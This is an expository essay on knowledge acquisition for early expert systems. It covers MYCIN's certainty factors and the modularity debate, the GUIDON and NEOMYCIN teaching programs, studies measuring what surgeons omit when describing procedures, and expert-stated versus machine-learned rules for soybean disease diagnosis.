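*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that nothing in MYCIN prevented it from using overlapping evidence several times. MYCIN's builders included overlapping evidence deliberately, because any given test result might be missing and a second route to the conclusion would keep the program working. To limit double counting, they grouped related findings into single rules where they could and adjusted the certainty factors on other rules to allow for the overlap. They call the whole solution "not entirely satisfactory". A factor adjusted in this way is right only while the overlapping rule stays the same, so a physician can no longer check or change either rule without considering the other.

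Reviewers would have had another difficulty with the factors, because a factor could combine how likely an organism was with how bad it would be to miss it. Two reviewers could agree on both of these and still disagree about the factor. Several organisms can infect a burn patient, for example, but *Pseudomonas* is especially dangerous and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it a higher factor to keep MYCIN from missing it.

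The group did repair a fault in how MYCIN handled conflicting evidence. MYCIN originally subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favor to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199, just below MYCIN's threshold for considering a conclusion. From about 1977, MYCIN divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which raises the result in this example to above 0.99.

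### The dispute over whether rules are modular

Yu's meningitis rules started an argument within the group in early 1976. Many had certainty factors between 0.05 and 0.2, too weak to matter alone, and Yu relied on these small pieces of clinical evidence to add up. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that an expert could not assign such a weight without considering everything else known about the patient.

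Clancey made his point with an invented program for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain is weak evidence for rain (0.1), and so are clouds (0.1), while summer is strong evidence against it (−0.9). Each rule had seemed valid to him when he wrote it, but MYCIN's formula at the time gave −0.71 for a cloudy summer day with that forecast. His own figure was 0.5, because he expected neither clouds nor a 20% forecast in summer, so both meant more to him then than in winter. The problem is that the season changes how much the other evidence is worth, which is different from counting the same evidence twice.

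Clancey also restated the condition that the formula needs if it is to agree with probability theory. If *h* is the conclusion and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two pieces of evidence, then

P(*e*₁ and *e*₂ | *h*) = P(*e*₁ | *h*) × P(*e*₂ | *h*),

and the same equation must hold when *h* is false. For the earlier example, this means that among patients with an *E. coli* infection, those on steroids have low white counts exactly as often as those who are not. The same has to be true among patients without *E. coli*. It is easy to see how this could fail, because some cancer patients take steroids alongside chemotherapy that lowers their white count. Clancey admitted that Shortliffe's thesis had stated these restrictions all along and that he, and he suspected most of the group, had failed to appreciate them.

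He suggested writing a single rule for findings that interact. Six findings have 63 possible combinations, so the number of possible rules grows quickly. Yu replied that his findings were independent and that keeping them separate let MYCIN cover subtle situations it would otherwise miss.

A decade later, Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, turned such doubts into a general argument, using MYCIN's certainty factors as their example. They call rules syntactically modular if an engineer can add or delete one without editing the rest, as in MYCIN, and semantically modular if each rule also keeps its meaning whatever other rules or facts are present. They argue that uncertain rules are rarely semantically modular, because practical knowledge seldom satisfies the restrictions this imposes.

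Rules that hold with certainty still hold when you learn new facts. A car with no battery cannot start, and learning that its headlights are dirty doesn't change that. But dim headlights are only evidence of a flat battery, and they are hardly evidence at all once you know that the lamps are covered in mud. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) argues that this difference is the root of the problem, because builders had forced non-modular knowledge into a form designed for modular knowledge.

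Shortliffe later helped to develop an alternative. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, argues that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. A belief network is a diagram of which facts depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. In the *E. coli* example, the person building the network could put weakened immunity between the two findings and the infection. Both findings would then affect the conclusion through weakened immunity, which the network would count once. But belief networks require experts to supply more numbers, and MYCIN's experts had been neither willing nor able to supply as many as probability theory required.

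The MYCIN group had a practical reply to such criticism before Heckerman and Horvitz wrote. In 1979, Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded study with the rules' factors rounded to coarser scales. With five intervals, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases in which the list of organisms changed, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment changed as well |
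|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when positive factors were rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. This is good evidence that the advice did not depend on fine distinctions between factors. It also counts against Yu's 1976 claim that his meningitis rules were sensitive to such distinctions, since rounding to fifths turns a factor of 0.05 into 0 and 0.15 into 0.2.

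The result is much weaker evidence that the rules were modular. Rounding changes the numbers but doesn't remove any overlap between rules. The steroids rule and the white-count rule would still both apply, and MYCIN would still add them. A direct test would have been to ask specialists how strongly they believed a conclusion given several findings at once, and compare their answers with MYCIN's totals, as Clancey did for the umbrella.

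*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives two better reasons why the overlaps did little damage. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. Also, one antibiotic works against many organisms, so MYCIN could rank the organisms wrongly and still recommend the right drug. Both reasons depend on the task. According to the same chapter, if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was correct.

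## GUIDON and NEOMYCIN: what MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey, who had objected to Yu's meningitis rules, later tried using them to teach medical students. If MYCIN's rules contained what specialists knew, students should be able to learn from them. His teaching program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. Teaching tested the rules in a new way, because students need to know why a rule is true, whereas a physician who wants a prescription may not ask.

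### Teaching from the rules

*Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes a typical GUIDON session. GUIDON gives the student a patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports. The student asks for anything else that seems relevant, such as whether the patient ever lived in California's San Joaquin Valley, and suggests which organisms might be causing the infection. MYCIN has already solved the case, so GUIDON can compare the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. GUIDON had about 450 rules and more than 100 cases to teach from.

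The program could also infer what a student knew. Suppose a patient has burns and a low white blood cell count, and the student suggests only *Pseudomonas*. The student was probably thinking of the burns, because MYCIN's rule about white counts also points to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. GUIDON's roughly 200 teaching rules contained no medicine. Clancey (1986) reports in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that it took about an hour to get GUIDON teaching from a rule base on structural engineering.

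One exchange convinced him that something was missing from MYCIN's rules. A student working on the case of a 34-year-old suggested *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON responded that age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, even though MYCIN had a rule that named *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55.

MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions. It first decides whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then considers particular organisms. The student had jumped ahead based on a few suggestive facts, as physicians do. GUIDON could not distinguish age, which was the actual evidence in this rule, from the other conditions, which only determined when to use it, so it would have rejected any reason the student gave.

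### An assumption hidden in the order of conditions

Another of MYCIN's rules, Rule 535, has five conditions:

1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence about the organism is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

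Only the fifth condition is a reason to suspect these organisms. The first three set the context. The fourth, on age, fails if the patient is a child, so MYCIN never asks whether the child is an alcoholic. If the fifth condition came before the fourth, the rule would reach the same conclusion about every patient, but MYCIN would ask about a nine-year-old's drinking. Nothing in the rule explains the order. The *Neisseria* rule has an age condition that looks just like this one, but there the patient's age is itself evidence.

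Rule 535 assumes that nobody under 18 is an alcoholic. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that this is a social fact, not a matter of definition, and suggests giving such assumptions certainty factors. He explains the rule by saying that alcoholics can inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that alcoholism weakens their resistance to infection. Both could also happen to a 16-year-old alcoholic, but the rule would not apply.

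### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey concluded that MYCIN's rules left out three kinds of knowledge. He illustrated them with a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old.

| Missing knowledge | Question it answers | Answer for the tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Why think about this now? | Before prescribing a drug, a physician goes through the reasons not to give it. |
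| Structure | How does this relate to other facts? | The patient's age, like pregnancy, is one of the patient factors that can rule out a drug. |
| Support | Why is the rule true? | Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. |

When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed the answer. If the user typed it again, MYCIN would show the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. This chain of rules is a complete record of the program's reasoning, but it provides none of the answers in the table.

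A consultation that Clancey reproduces shows the gap in strategy. MYCIN asks whether the patient has a recent history of alcoholism and, four questions later, whether the patient's spleen has ever been removed. Both questions help it decide whether *Diplococcus* is the cause, so a physician would probably ask them together. MYCIN separates them because it tries competing rules in the order people happened to enter them, so a student who wanted to know why the spleen came up so late would find no medical reason.

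The rule base left out structural knowledge, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The white-count rule went straight from a laboratory number to three organisms. A physician would add that weakened immunity lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause infections, and that these three organisms are among those bacteria. The steroids rule relies on the same intermediate steps, so writing them down might have alerted someone to the double counting.

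### Why the reason for a rule matters

The tetracycline rule puzzled Clancey soon after he joined the MYCIN project in 1975, and he wrote an essay about why it was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

A physician could usually follow the rule without knowing the reason for it. But suppose a young child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows that the rule exists to protect children's teeth will give the drug, because saving the child's life matters more than preventing discoloured teeth. MYCIN has no basis for making this exception. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, another chapter of the MYCIN group's 1984 book, adds that without the reason, it is hard to know how far the age condition can safely be stretched.

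The group had deliberately left out many reasons and intermediate steps. Its members often discussed more detailed rules, but omitted them if the detail would not improve MYCIN's advice or make it clearer to clinicians. The chapter compares this to how physicians treat heart failure with diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. They usually consider how the drug works only if the patient fails to respond. The omissions were sensible for a program with a physician in charge, but they left MYCIN without the knowledge that people rely on when a rule stops working.

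Clancey describes a real case that "violates all the rules". A form of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus associated with the San Joaquin Valley, had unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus there. A program whose rules link the fungus only to people who have been to the valley would miss these patients, but a physician who knows that infection depends on exposure to the fungus can work out that the fungus, rather than the patient, has travelled.

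It's less clear how much support to record. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonding, and most people are satisfied long before that. Clancey wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a standard course of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Most rules gave evidence for only one of these steps. The explanation of Rule 535, for instance, covers how organisms reach the lungs, but the reader must already know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

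### Did physicians ever reason through the missing steps?

Experts often could not fill these gaps. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not explain why the rules were correct. Others gave explanations that were "so slow in coming and so tentative" that he thought the physicians could not be describing steps they consciously followed. He doesn't say how many physicians or rules this involved, so it is an experienced interviewer's impression rather than a measurement.

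Researchers often called MYCIN's rules "compiled knowledge", by analogy with software that translates a readable program into a faster form. The phrase can mean two different things. Physicians may once have worked through each step, from steroids to weakened immunity to infection, and with practice skipped the middle step. Clancey cites Szolovits and Pauker, who held this view in 1978 and wrote that the first principles used by students are "compiled out" of an expert's reasoning. Physicians may instead have learned the connection between steroids and certain infections directly, from teachers or patients, and never used the middle step. Clancey allowed for this too, writing that the causal models behind the rules "may be incomplete or never even learned".

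The slow answers don't show whether the physician once used the steps and forgot them or never used them at all, since a physician trying to remember forgotten chemistry would hesitate just as much as one inventing an explanation on the spot. The difference matters a lot for elicitation. Patient questioning might recover steps the physician once used, and so might interviewing a student who still uses them. But if the physician never used them, more questioning will only produce an explanation made up for the interviewer.

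Such an explanation could still be correct. Pharmacologists know what tetracycline does to teeth, even if a particular physician never learned it. For other rules, nobody has the full explanation. Clancey describes "compromised host", the medical term for a patient with weakened defences, as a label for a poorly understood causal pattern.

A useful rule can also come with a wrong explanation. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. According to Clancey, biological research had discredited the explanation, but the rule still held. An expert could have given this explanation quickly and confidently, so a fluent answer is not good evidence that the reason is right.

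### NEOMYCIN: separating strategy from medicine

Clancey and Reed Letsinger next rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program. In *NEOMYCIN*, they describe the program's main idea as stating the strategy for diagnosis separately from the medical facts, so that a teaching program could use both.

They based the strategy on a Stanford physician, Tim Beckett, who was known as a good teacher. They recorded interviews with him and his discussions with students, and found that he often gave advice about diagnosis without mentioning any particular disease. He asked one group, "before we go down infections, are there any other things you can think of?"

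NEOMYCIN expresses this kind of advice in metarules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge. MYCIN already had a few. Under one, if the infection is a pelvic abscess, the program tries rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. It uses this order because Enterobacteriaceae are a more common cause, but the metarule doesn't include that reason, and other infections would need their own metarules. NEOMYCIN's metarules contain no medical terms. One directs the program to consider the common causes of the suspected disease, which are listed in a separate store of medical facts.

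Another metarule makes the program pursue unusual causes. If bacterial meningitis is one of its hypotheses, NEOMYCIN looks up the unusual causes and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. It considers gram-negative rods first, and a low white count would be evidence for them. But before asking about the white count, NEOMYCIN asks, as a physician would, the broader question of whether anything has weakened the patient's defences. By 1986 the program had 75 metarules, which used about 170 kinds of relation between facts, diseases and rules.

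This filled much of the gap in strategy and structure. For example, when NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had had seizures, a user could see that it was testing for meningitis and which metarule had led it to do so. Clancey's group also reused the strategy in a program that diagnosed faults in iron castings.

NEOMYCIN still lacked support knowledge, so it could show a student when to use a medical rule but not why the rule was true. Clancey had focused on strategy and structure partly to avoid what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations". The metarules also had an order that the program could not explain, the same problem MYCIN's rules had. Clancey acknowledged that there was "apparently no end to this criticism".

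The rebuilding also required many hours of consultation with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, to work out what each condition was for. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* says that the rules were difficult for anyone else to modify. The missing reasons therefore made the rule base harder to maintain, though they did little harm to its advice.

The evidence that NEOMYCIN worked better is thin. Clancey (1985), in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, describes it as a model of one physician's reasoning in a limited area of medicine, and as a sketch rather than a completed program. He proposed to judge it by whether it could both give advice and teach, and by whether its strategy made sense given the task and the limits of human thinking. A year later, he reported that Beckett's best student reasoned as Beckett taught, which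 shows that at least one person could follow the strategy. His group was also testing whether a program could use NEOMYCIN to infer students' reasoning, but the "students" were altered versions of NEOMYCIN. The 1986 review includes no trial of whether real students learned more from the new program than from GUIDON.

### What a justification can establish

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, says that he originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but had come to prefer calling it a design rationale. A design rationale explains what was wrong with an earlier version of the model, given how people had used it. He argued that people can produce any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a justification does not prove that the rule is true.

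He also rejected the idea that knowledge engineers transfer finished knowledge from an expert's head to a program. In the 1970s, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

This seems right about some parts of the tetracycline rule and wrong about others. Whether the drug binds to growing teeth is a matter of chemistry and doesn't depend on who is using the rule or why. But chemistry doesn't determine whether discoloured teeth are bad enough to rule out a drug, or what the exact age limit should be, which is eight in Clancey's 1983 paper and seven in his later accounts. People chose these parts of the rule for a purpose, and may have good reason to change them if the purpose changes.

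Clancey still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support was valid, but he warned that spelling out more of an expert's reasoning can make a program less robust. NEOMYCIN had a metarule for asking general questions before specific ones. An engineer could replace it with the conditions under which physicians do this, such as when they are in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need data on how rare each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry, and it would no longer ask general questions in other situations where they might help.

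These gaps limit what a reviewer can learn from checking a program's work one step at a time. Suppose a program leaves tetracycline out of its recommendations for a six-year-old. A reviewer who has the rule and the child's date of birth can confirm in seconds that the program applied the rule correctly. But this check doesn't show whether leaving out the drug was right for this child. To judge that, the reviewer needs either the reason for the rule or evidence that following it has worked well for similar patients. MYCIN's rules did well in the blinded meningitis study without any recorded reasons, so a good record may be enough in ordinary cases. In unusual cases the reason matters more, but the glucose example shows that the reviewer cannot simply trust the reason an expert gives.

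The problem is worse when a rule's hidden assumption is false. A reviewer checking the case of a 16-year-old alcoholic with meningitis would agree that Rule 535 does not apply, because the patient is not over 17. Every step would pass review, even though nobody had considered whether the patient's drinking pointed to *Diplococcus*.

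## Surgeons describing their own procedures: how much experts omit

Clancey's remark that physicians often could not justify MYCIN's rules was an impression from interviews. Researchers in surgical education later measured how much experts omit by comparing what surgeons said about a procedure with a longer list of the actions and decisions it involves. The surgeons typically left out about half of the actions and about two-thirds of the decisions.

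The longer lists come from cognitive task analysis, which Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe in *Cognitive Task Analysis* as a set of semi-structured interviewing techniques. The interviewer goes through the procedure with a surgeon, asking at each point what the surgeon does, what the alternatives are, and what would make the surgeon choose one over another. The researchers then turn the answers into a checklist.

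### Three procedures

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of the main artery in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The nine surgeons without this interview omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, although having the instruments made descriptions more complete. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the others.

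That comparison depends heavily on one person, who may have been more forthcoming than the other nine. An eleventh surgeon approved the account from the interview. If this account was also the standard for completeness, as seems likely, the interview was bound to score well.

Two studies at the University of Southern California give separate figures for actions and decisions. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They then interviewed the same surgeons and listed 26 steps and, separately, the decisions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the throat to open an airway. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching it, interviewed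 them and three others, and listed 27 actions, 5 decisions and 14 items of clinical knowledge.

| Share omitted while teaching | Colonoscopy, surgeon A | Colonoscopy, surgeon B | Colonoscopy, surgeon C | Cricothyrotomy, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the surgeon did not mention | 39% | 54% | 50% | 51% |
| Actions the surgeon did not explain how to do | 50% | 70% | 74% | 87% |
| Decisions | 57% | 75% | 62% | 73% |

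The cricothyrotomy surgeons also omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The cricothyrotomy list has only five decisions, so forgetting one lowers a surgeon's score by 20 percentage points. Sullivan and colleagues give the number of colonoscopy decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. Their percentages fit 16 better, which would mean the three surgeons mentioned seven, four and six decisions. One analyst did all the interviews, so nobody knows whether a second would have produced the same list. Still, in all four columns, surgeons were more likely to name an action than to explain it or to mention a decision.

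### What an omission means

Some of the omissions are reasonable. The colonoscopy list begins with obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, and a surgeon might assume that a resident knows to do both. The residents were also watching, so they could see some of what the surgeon didn't mention.

Sullivan and colleagues tried to keep their surgeons, all known in their department as outstanding teachers, from simplifying for beginners by telling them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The cricothyrotomy study has a better check, because interviewers first asked the surgeons to recall the procedure without prompting and without a learner to consider. The surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 items, compared with about 18 when they had been teaching. Tailoring the lesson to a beginner therefore explains little of what they left out.

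The interviewer's questions then raised the average from 20 items to 31. Sullivan and colleagues attribute omissions to practice, which makes skills automatic until experts have "literally lost access" to the steps. That explanation is too strong for the 11 added items, which the surgeons left out when given a general request for a full description but could supply with some questioning.

The same objection applies to the omission rates as a whole. The lists come from interviews, so they contain only what surgeons could put into words or at least recognise as correct. Knowledge that none of them could express isn't on any list, so nobody can score it as missing. The rates are a useful measure of how incomplete an expert's ordinary account is, but they provide very little evidence about tacit knowledge in the strict sense.

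One of the colonoscopy decisions, "Determine how much you can push without causing harm," suggests where the tacit knowledge may lie. A surgeon who mentioned this decision got credit for it, but a resident who memorised it would still not know how hard to push. That presumably depends on how the resistance feels and how the patient reacts. The researchers also wrote a fuller document for residents, with options for each decision, which may go further. But a checklist can name every decision and still leave out how to make the difficult ones. A supervisor could use the list to confirm that a trainee had thought about how hard to push, but only another surgeon could confirm that the trainee had got it right.

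### How much another surgeon adds

Interviewing more surgeons is the obvious remedy for these omissions. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because research in other fields suggested that two to five experts were enough, but they admit that nobody knew the right number for surgery. They report a percentage for each surgeon without saying which steps overlapped, so readers can't tell how much each one added. Together, the three could have explained anywhere from half of the 26 steps to all of them.

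The cricothyrotomy figures give a rough answer. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers made what is probably the same list for this procedure. They interviewed six surgeons separately and sent each one a write-up to correct, then merged the six write-ups and sent the result to everyone for another round of corrections. Careful questioning recovered 11 items from an average surgeon, bringing that surgeon's total to 31 of the 46. The other 15 must have come from the other five surgeons or from the corrections.

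Each additional surgeon might add fewer new items than the one before. If each surgeon, when prompted, has a 67% chance of giving any particular item, and surgeons' omissions are independent, a second surgeon would raise coverage from 67% to 89%, and a third to 96%. Without prompting, coverage would rise from 44% with one surgeon to 69% with two and 82% with three. Surgeons who trained in similar ways probably forget similar things, so in practice each additional surgeon would add less than this.

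Shared omissions make it hard to know when to stop adding experts. If a fourth surgeon adds nothing new, the list may be complete, or all four surgeons may have left out the same things. A larger group helps only with the gaps that differ from person to person. In *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recorded 20 experienced endoscopists thinking aloud, but even a group that size could miss a step that practice had made automatic for everyone.

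Campbell and colleagues came fairly close to a test that does not depend on what surgeons say. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn cricothyrotomy either from the usual lesson or from one based on the six-surgeon list. Five surgeons, who did not know which lesson each learner had taken, then watched the learners perform the procedure on a model. Learners taught from the list averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the others averaged 15.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006).

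The surgeons scored the learners on a checklist taken from the same list as the new lesson, and the instructor for that lesson was also one of the six surgeons interviewed. The trial shows that people who learn from a list do more of what is on it. If all six surgeons had forgotten something important, it would have been missing from both the lesson and the checklist, and no learner would have lost a point. Campbell and colleagues recommend that future studies look at complications and other patient outcomes, which would expose an omission of this kind.

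Learners given the ordinary lesson did about 80% of what was on the checklist, although surgeons filmed teaching the same procedure mentioned only half of the actions. The lesson included slides with pictures of each step, a demonstration, and guided practice with feedback. Learners evidently pick up much that an expert doesn't say when they watch the procedure and are corrected. PUFF's expert likewise supplied much of his knowledge by objecting to the program's mistakes.

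Sullivan and colleagues estimate that the work on colonoscopy took about 30 hours, though it covered only one procedure and three surgeons. They also cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise.

### The dispute over verbal reports

Psychologists had already argued about whether to believe what experts say under questioning. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little access to the processes behind their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation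 give whatever explanation seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what you ask and when. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are paying attention to, and this changes their thinking very little, though it may slow them down. Reports become unreliable when an interviewer asks for reasons the person never attended to, or asks long afterwards. Ericsson and Simon also expected experts to have less to report than novices, because practice makes some steps automatic.

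Both sides would expect surgeons to leave things out, but they disagree about how far to trust what surgeons do say. The surgical studies don't clearly meet the conditions that Ericsson and Simon approved of. A surgeon describing a colonoscopy to a resident is explaining it rather than just voicing thoughts, and the interviews came afterwards and included questions about how the surgeon had made each decision.

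So, like the physicians who gave Clancey their reasons, the surgeons may have remembered some of the 11 items they added under questioning and worked out others on the spot. An analyst can use the film to check what a surgeon did, but not why the surgeon stopped pushing. This may not matter much for a training checklist, but it matters to someone who hopes the list contains whatever makes the surgeon good at the job.

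### Comparing ways to question an expert

Builders of expert systems mostly relied on interviews, and for years they had little evidence on whether other methods worked better. *The Efficacy of Knowledge Elicitation Techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) reports experiments comparing interviews with three alternatives. In thinking aloud, the expert talks through their reasoning while working on examples. In card sorting, the expert sorts cards naming the items into piles and explains how the piles differ. In laddering, the interviewer repeatedly asks for broader and narrower categories until the expert's classification is written down.

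Thinking aloud did worst, taking more time and producing less usable knowledge. Card sorting and laddering compared well with interviews, although knowledge engineers seldom used them. This is awkward for anyone who follows Ericsson and Simon's advice, because thinking aloud also has the best claim to accuracy.

These experiments used classification tasks, such as identifying rocks, and sorting cards is a natural way to learn how someone classifies things. It's much less obvious how card sorting could be used to learn when to stop pushing a colonoscope. The amount of knowledge a session produces is also an imperfect measure of its value. PUFF's expert approved rules that gave wrong diagnoses once they ran together, and counting rules would have favored a method that produced more of them.

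### Was acquisition really the obstacle?

In *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck*, Cullen and Bryman (1988) surveyed expert-system projects to test the claim that knowledge acquisition was the main obstacle to building such systems. The claim was common by then, but it was repeated more often than it was tested. They concluded that it was due for reassessment.

The record of individual systems partly supports their doubts. MYCIN's builders got good rules from their experts, then ran into trouble with typing, interruptions and physicians' schedules. But surveys of builders may understate how hard acquisition is. Builders who follow Hayes-Roth's advice would report little trouble with it because they avoid the problems where it is hardest. Builders may also not realise what their experts have left out. The surgeons in these studies were trying to be thorough, and without the longer list to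 compare them with, their lessons might well have seemed complete.

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent several years observing AI laboratories, thought the engineers were part of the problem. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she argued that they treated knowledge as something stored in one expert's head, ready for someone to extract. They therefore interviewed experts, often only one for each system, and rarely watched them work. When the answers came slowly or contradicted each other, the engineers tended to blame the difficulty of extraction and seldom questioned their own view of knowledge. They were especially likely to miss knowledge that people share with colleagues or that seems too ordinary to mention, and Forsythe saw this as one source of the systems' brittleness.

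Her fieldwork can show what engineers assumed, but not that they would have built better programs with different assumptions. PUFF and MYCIN did well with rules that came largely from conversations about cases. But her account does explain omissions that better questioning would not fix. Sullivan and colleagues write of breaking down "our experts' automated knowledge into concrete measurable steps", which is close to the view she criticised, although they did film the surgeons at work.

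One of their decision points is whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. In many hospitals a nurse watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure during a colonoscopy and speaks up if something is wrong. The surgeon may never have needed to know exactly what the nurse looks for. If so, no amount of questioning that surgeon, or a second or third one, would recover it. The interviewer would have to notice that the nurse was part of the judgment and ask her.

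## Soybean diseases: rules told by an expert against rules learned from cases

Experts who cannot explain a decision can usually still make it. In the 1970s, some researchers therefore stopped asking experts for explanations and instead wrote programs that searched for rules in cases the experts had already decided, a method known as rule induction. Michalski and Chilausky, in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (1980), compared rule induction with the usual method of writing down what experts say. The learned rules did much better at diagnosing soybean diseases than the rules experts had stated.

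### How the team obtained each set of rules

The experiment covered 15 diseases and 35 descriptors, with 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing (Bloedorn, *Soybean data explanation*, 1992). A descriptor is a question about the plant or its surroundings with a fixed set of answers, such as whether rainfall was below normal, normal or above normal. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the rules in detail. By then the work had become an advisory program called PLANT/ds, with 17 diseases and 41 descriptors.

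The team chose descriptors that a grower could report reliably without a microscope or training in plant pathology. It also avoided distinctions that would not affect a diagnosis, so the first question about the leaves was only whether they were normal. These choices made answering each question a checkable subtask.

For the expert rules, the team wrote down how plant pathologists said they made their diagnoses. Simple lists of conditions could not express this well. Some signs mattered only at certain times. Downy mildew, for example, should produce mouldy seeds in September and October, but healthy seeds in August are not evidence either way. The pathologists also considered some signs crucial and others only confirmatory, so the team gave the crucial signs 80% of a rule's score and the confirmatory signs 20%.

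For the learned rules, a program received the descriptors and a pathologist's diagnosis for each training case. It looked for combinations of answers that held for one disease and excluded the others. PLANT/ds scored every rule by how closely the plant matched it and ranked the diseases by score. If another disease came within 0.2 of the highest score, PLANT/ds listed it as an alternative.

| Result on 340 test cases | Expert rules | Learned rules |
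|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

These figures are from the 1983 account, but the test is probably the 1980 experiment, since the number of test cases is the same. Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976) reported a similar result from an earlier version of the comparison in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease Diagnostic Rules*. In that version, the expert's rules scored 83% and the learned rules scored over 99%, according to Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction*.

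### Why the expert rules did worse

The expert rules almost always listed the correct disease, but in about 85 of the 340 cases they ranked another disease first. The pathologists may have left out the signs that separate similar diseases, or the program may have combined the signs badly.

An example that Michalski and colleagues work through suggests that the combination was at least partly to blame. A plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August. The expert rule for powdery mildew has three crucial signs, all present, which average 1. Only one of its two confirmatory signs is present, which gives 0.5. The rule's score is therefore

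0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Growth on the lower surface of the leaves is a crucial sign of downy mildew, and a plant that lacks even one of the crucial signs probably has some other disease. This plant lacks this sign but has all the others. Because the program averages the crucial signs, downy mildew still scores 0.79 and appears as an alternative. Under the pathologists' description, the missing sign would have ruled it out, or nearly so.

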